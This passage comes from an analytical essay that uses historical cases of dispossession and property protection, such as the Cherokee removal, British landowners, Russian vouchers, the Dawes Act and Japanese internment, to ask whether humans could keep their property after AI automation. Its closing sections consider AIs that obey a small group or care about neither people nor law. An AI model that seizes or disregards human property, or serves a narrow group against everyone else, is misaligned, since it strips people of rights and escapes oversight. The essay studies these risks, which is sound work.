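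The Cherokee removal also counts against the idea that robbing one group frightens everyone else. White Americans kept planting and investing afterward because they could see that the Cherokees were the target and they weren't. In 1832 Georgia gave out the Cherokees' land by lottery, and nearly every white man who had lived in the state for three years could enter. The lottery distributed property fairly widely, but it depended on taking that property from the Cherokees.

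### Britain's landowners

In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and their families dominated Parliament. Two generations later they had lost most of their political power and much of their relative wealth, though nobody had conquered them. A sceptic of the idea that people could live as rentiers on an AI economy uses Europe's aristocracy as a warning. Landowners held most of the capital when industrialization began, so one might have expected them to end up owning the factories, canals and railways, which needed enormous amounts of it.

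The sceptic's main explanation is that wealth took a new form. Factories earned more than farmland and could multiply much faster. Many industrialists began with one mill and a small loan, then grew by reinvesting their profits, so a landowner who wanted a share of every business often could not buy one.

Landlords also couldn't capture manufacturers' gains by raising rents. They could charge farmers almost everything above subsistence because they knew roughly what a field would yield and tenants had few alternatives. But manufacturers knew what a mill would earn on a particular site and landlords didn't, so manufacturers kept much of the gain. Similarly, AIs that could own property might build up savings because human investors couldn't tell how much the AIs' projects were worth.

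The sceptic concludes that original owners' share of wealth must dwindle unless they capture all new wealth. This is true in the very long run, but the speed depends on how much new wealth goes to others. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year, original owners start with everything, and some of the growth on their wealth goes to newcomers. If newcomers get 1% of that growth, the original owners' share takes about 415 years to halve. At 10% it takes 41 years, and at 50% it takes eight. The sceptic guesses that incumbents now capture less than half of new value, which would make their share fall very fast.

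British figures make it possible to compare three causes of the landowners' decline: slower growth, taxation and seizure.

British landowners at first lost ground mostly because farming grew more slowly than the rest of the economy. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimate that farming's share of British national income fell from about 20% in 1851 to about 6% in 1901. Farm income was around £105 million in both years, while the whole economy roughly tripled in money terms. The income of a family that lived off farmland therefore fell by about two-thirds relative to the national total, even if the family kept all its land. Cheap American grain made this worse, and English farm rents fell by roughly a quarter between the mid-1870s and the mid-1890s.

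Taxes became heavy later. Parliament introduced estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of only 8%, then raised that rate to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. A family that paid the top rate on its whole estate in 1920 and again in 1950 would have kept 12% of it, before counting any growth. If it owned only farmland, it would have kept about 34%, because from 1949 the law cut the rate on farmland by 45%. Many families avoided much of the tax by giving land to their heirs well before death.

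Landowners lost almost nothing to outright seizure. When the state took over their rights to coal royalties under a 1938 act, it paid them about £66 million. In Ireland, governments lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords, and by 1920 tenants had bought more than half of the island's land. Irish landlords faced boycotts and political pressure to sell, but they were paid for their land.

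It would be wrong to add these losses together, since many landowners also had urban property, mines or railway shares. The Grosvenor family became richer than ever because London spread across its fields. But landowners as a group first lost ground economically, then had to share the vote with more people, and the House of Lords lost its veto in 1911. The heaviest taxes came only after that, and two world wars gave governments a reason to impose them.

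British courts never stopped upholding the land titles of the aristocracy and gentry. The writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that these families still owned about 30% of England. An AI that enforced property law perfectly would have left them in the same position, owning a great deal of land that accounted for a much smaller part of the economy than it once had.

Restrictions on sale also hurt some landowners. Legal settlements stopped the holders of many estates from selling family land, to protect later generations from a spendthrift heir. An act of 1882 let holders sell, but by then grain prices were already falling, and the settlements had kept families invested in agriculture as it shrank. Making a house or data centre inalienable would carry the same risk, which an inalienable share of a fund that owns everything would avoid.

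The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to who gains. British landowners lost relative wealth to other people, and wealth stayed extremely concentrated, with the richest 1% owning around 70% of it in the early 1900s. If AIs can't own property, a similar shift would move wealth from people with houses and shares in old companies to people with shares in new ones. Humanity as a whole would lose relative wealth as the aristocrats did only if AIs could own what they earned. A duke whose relative wealth fell by two-thirds was still rich. The sceptic expects most people to be comfortable too, but that depends on how much they own when the change begins.

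### Russia's vouchers

The critic who wants to ban the sale of shares in space cites Russia as a warning. From October 1992 the Russian government issued about 144 million vouchers, nearly one per person. Each had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and people could use them to bid for shares in state companies until mid-1994. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said a voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars.

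Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, which wiped out most people's savings, and few Russians knew which companies were worth owning. Many sold their vouchers on the street. The price of a voucher fell to around 4,000 roubles, or about $5, in the first half of 1993 and reached roughly $20 near the end of the voucher programme. Even at $20 each, all the vouchers were worth less than $3 billion, in a country with some of the world's largest reserves of oil, gas and metals. About a third of the vouchers went to investment funds, many of which later collapsed or disappeared.

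Ownership in Russia became very concentrated. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that by 2003 some 22 business groups controlled about 40% of sales in the industries they studied. This was only partly because people sold their vouchers cheaply. Most companies chose a scheme that let managers and workers buy a majority of the shares on easy terms, and managers often told the workers how to vote. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged some of the most valuable shares it still held as security. The banks then arranged the auctions of those shares and often won them. One bank's owners got 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million.

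A ban on selling vouchers would have stopped people from accepting $5 for them, but it would have done nothing about the managers or the later auctions. The closest parallel in AI would be a government that gave every citizen a few shares in AI companies, kept the best ones, and sold those to insiders when it ran short of money.

### Allotment under the Dawes Act

Assadi's essay mentions the Cherokees' removal but not the later policy of allotment, which is a better test of a ban on sale. The Dawes Act of 1887 broke up land that tribes had held in common. Typically, the head of a family got 160 acres and other people got less. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it or be charged property tax on it. Congress intended the trust partly to protect people new to private ownership from buyers who would cheat them.

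Congress began to loosen the ban 15 years later:

- In 1902 it let heirs sell land they had inherited, with official approval.
- In 1906 it let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone officials considered "competent".
- In 1917 the Indian Office began handing out full titles much more freely, sometimes to people who didn't want them.

Full title meant that owners could sell, mortgage or lose the land for unpaid taxes, and many soon did.

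The commonly cited figures for Native American land loss come from John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, who gave them to Congress in 1934. Native Americans had held 138 million acres in 1887 and had 48 million left, a loss of 65%. Collier was campaigning to end allotment, so he had a reason to stress the damage, but the components roughly add up. About 60 million of the lost acres had never been allotted to individual Native Americans. Tribes had ceded them, or the government had declared them surplus and opened them to settlers. Individual Native owners and their heirs lost about 27 million more, which leaves 3 million of the 90 million unexplained.

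A permanent ban on sale would have saved at most about a third of the land. The larger loss happened when the government decided how much each family needed and treated the rest as available. A scheme that gave everyone a plot in space and left the remainder to whoever held power would have the same weakness.

Congress ended allotment in 1934 and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. That stopped most of the losses, but it created other problems. Because heirs could rarely sell or divide the plots, some now have hundreds of owners. The government also agreed in 2009 to a $3.4 billion settlement over its poor accounts of the income from trust land, though AI trustees would presumably keep better ones.

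A ban on sale also had mixed results in Mexico. After its revolution, the government broke up many large estates and gave land to villages as *ejidos*, which members could farm but not sell. These communities now hold more than half of the country's land, so the policy made ownership widespread and kept it that way. But Sellars and Alix-Garcia note that other researchers link *ejidos* with political corruption and poor development. Members with such limited rights depended on officials, who could reward loyal voters. Since Mexico allowed members to privatize the land in 1992, income inequality has risen more in municipalities where they sold more of it to outsiders.

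### Weak owners who keep their rights

The powerful don't always rob the weak. One defender of property rights in an AI economy cites pensioners, who still own their houses, as well as disabled people and rich people who live on investments. Another cites the Amish, a Christian group that rejects much modern technology. Different things protect these groups, and some of those protections wouldn't work against AIs.

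Pensioners can vote, and many do. In the 2020 US presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Pensioners also have children and grandchildren who vote and who work in the tax offices and police forces that would have to seize the houses. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, a federal judge ruled that Michigan's constitution did not protect city pensions from cuts. Even so, the final plan cut most former office workers' basic pensions by only 4.5%, though it also ended their cost-of-living increases. Some of the city's financial creditors lost most of what they were owed. Foundations and the state contributed hundreds of millions of dollars to soften the pension cuts and save the city's art collection.

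Relatives offer only limited protection. One participant in the same debate notes that families resisted when the Nazis killed disabled people. Protests by relatives and clergy helped persuade Hitler to halt the central killing programme in August 1941, but by then the Nazis had murdered about 70,000 people under it. Doctors and nurses then continued the killing less openly, through starvation and drugs, and the total reached about 250,000.

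About 400,000 Amish people live in North America. Many don't vote, but they benefit from courts and sympathetic neighbours. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. The story embarrassed the government, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax. The exemption cost little because they gave up the benefits too. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But it refused an Amish employer a similar tax exemption for his workers, partly because the tax system couldn't function if every religious group could opt out.

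The Amish farm, build furniture and pay income and property taxes, so they are a poor example of useless people whom the strong leave alone. Taking their land would also require lawmakers to make an exception to rules that protect every church and every farmer, and many other Americans would feel threatened.

Governments have sometimes found it easy to make exceptions to property rights. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent on the West Coast into camps, and many had to sell farms and shops for very little. About two-thirds were citizens, but most of their immigrant parents could not vote because the law barred them from becoming citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944. Other Californians kept investing, since they had no reason to think they would be next. In 1988 Congress gave each survivor $20,000 and an apology.

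Comparing the two groups suggests that a general rule protects weak owners when other people can imagine losing the same protection, but works poorly when everyone can see who would lose it and who would not. This weakens Assadi's argument, because few distinctions would be clearer than the one between people and AIs. He could fairly answer that white Americans never expected to become Japanese or Cherokee, whereas most AIs could expect to become obsolete and might then need the same protection.

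### What would remain under superintelligence

Each of these protections depended on human voters, officials or neighbours. After full automation, whatever protection remains will depend on what the AIs obey.

| Protection | AIs follow the law | AIs obey a small group | AIs care about neither people nor law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Works if the law gives elections real power | Works only while the group needs consent | None |
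| Relatives | Weak, since AI officials have none | Strong for the group's own families and friends | None |
| Courts | Strong, if judges are independent | Only where the group allows it | None |
| Cost of making exceptions | A useful extra | Some, while members fear one another | Some, while AIs fear one another |

The greatest loss for owners who lack power would be the protection of having relatives among the police, because developers would have to train AIs deliberately to hesitate as human police do. Votes and courts could become more reliable if AIs followed the law, since a president like Andrew Jackson couldn't ignore a ruling if the army refused to help him. But a constitutional amendment could still override that protection, as it did for India's princes.

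Of the four, only the cost of making exceptions could protect people from unaligned AIs. It did little for the Cherokees or for Japanese Americans, so I would not rely on it alone. It would most help people who owned the same kind of asset as powerful owners. For example, if a small shareholder and an AI both owned shares in the same fund, a law cancelling those shares would hurt them both.

### Choosing the cases

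Anyone can make history support a conclusion by picking the right examples. Kokotajlo anticipates this objection. He says he is not a historian, and that when he began writing he had only the examples of Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire. He predicted that he would find a similar story from the same period, and that morning found Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. This prediction makes his evidence stronger than if he had simply recalled three cases that fit. But he was still looking for a successful conqueror, and failed expeditions are much harder to find.

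Assadi's examples have the opposite bias. Nobles who kept their land left lawsuits, grants and portraits, and one surviving copy of the Isabel case runs to 210 folios. A village that died in an epidemic left almost nothing. Looking at royal families also makes conquest seem gentler than it was, because conquerors need a few local rulers and can find them easily. A small shareholder after full automation would be much more like a villager than a noble.

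The cases of wide distribution are just as selective, since Russia and the Dawes Act both went badly. Japan's land reform went better. After the Second World War, the government bought land from landlords, with payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and sold it cheaply to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10%. A later law limited how much land a family could own and who could buy it, and small farmers kept most of the land for decades. But they could also live by working their land, which people would no longer be able to do after automation.

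A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at the results. Someone could take every large land distribution since 1900 and count how many of the original recipients or their heirs still held their claims 50 years later. The answer would help people design dividends and rules on sale. It would be much weaker evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people, because both sides in every case would be human.
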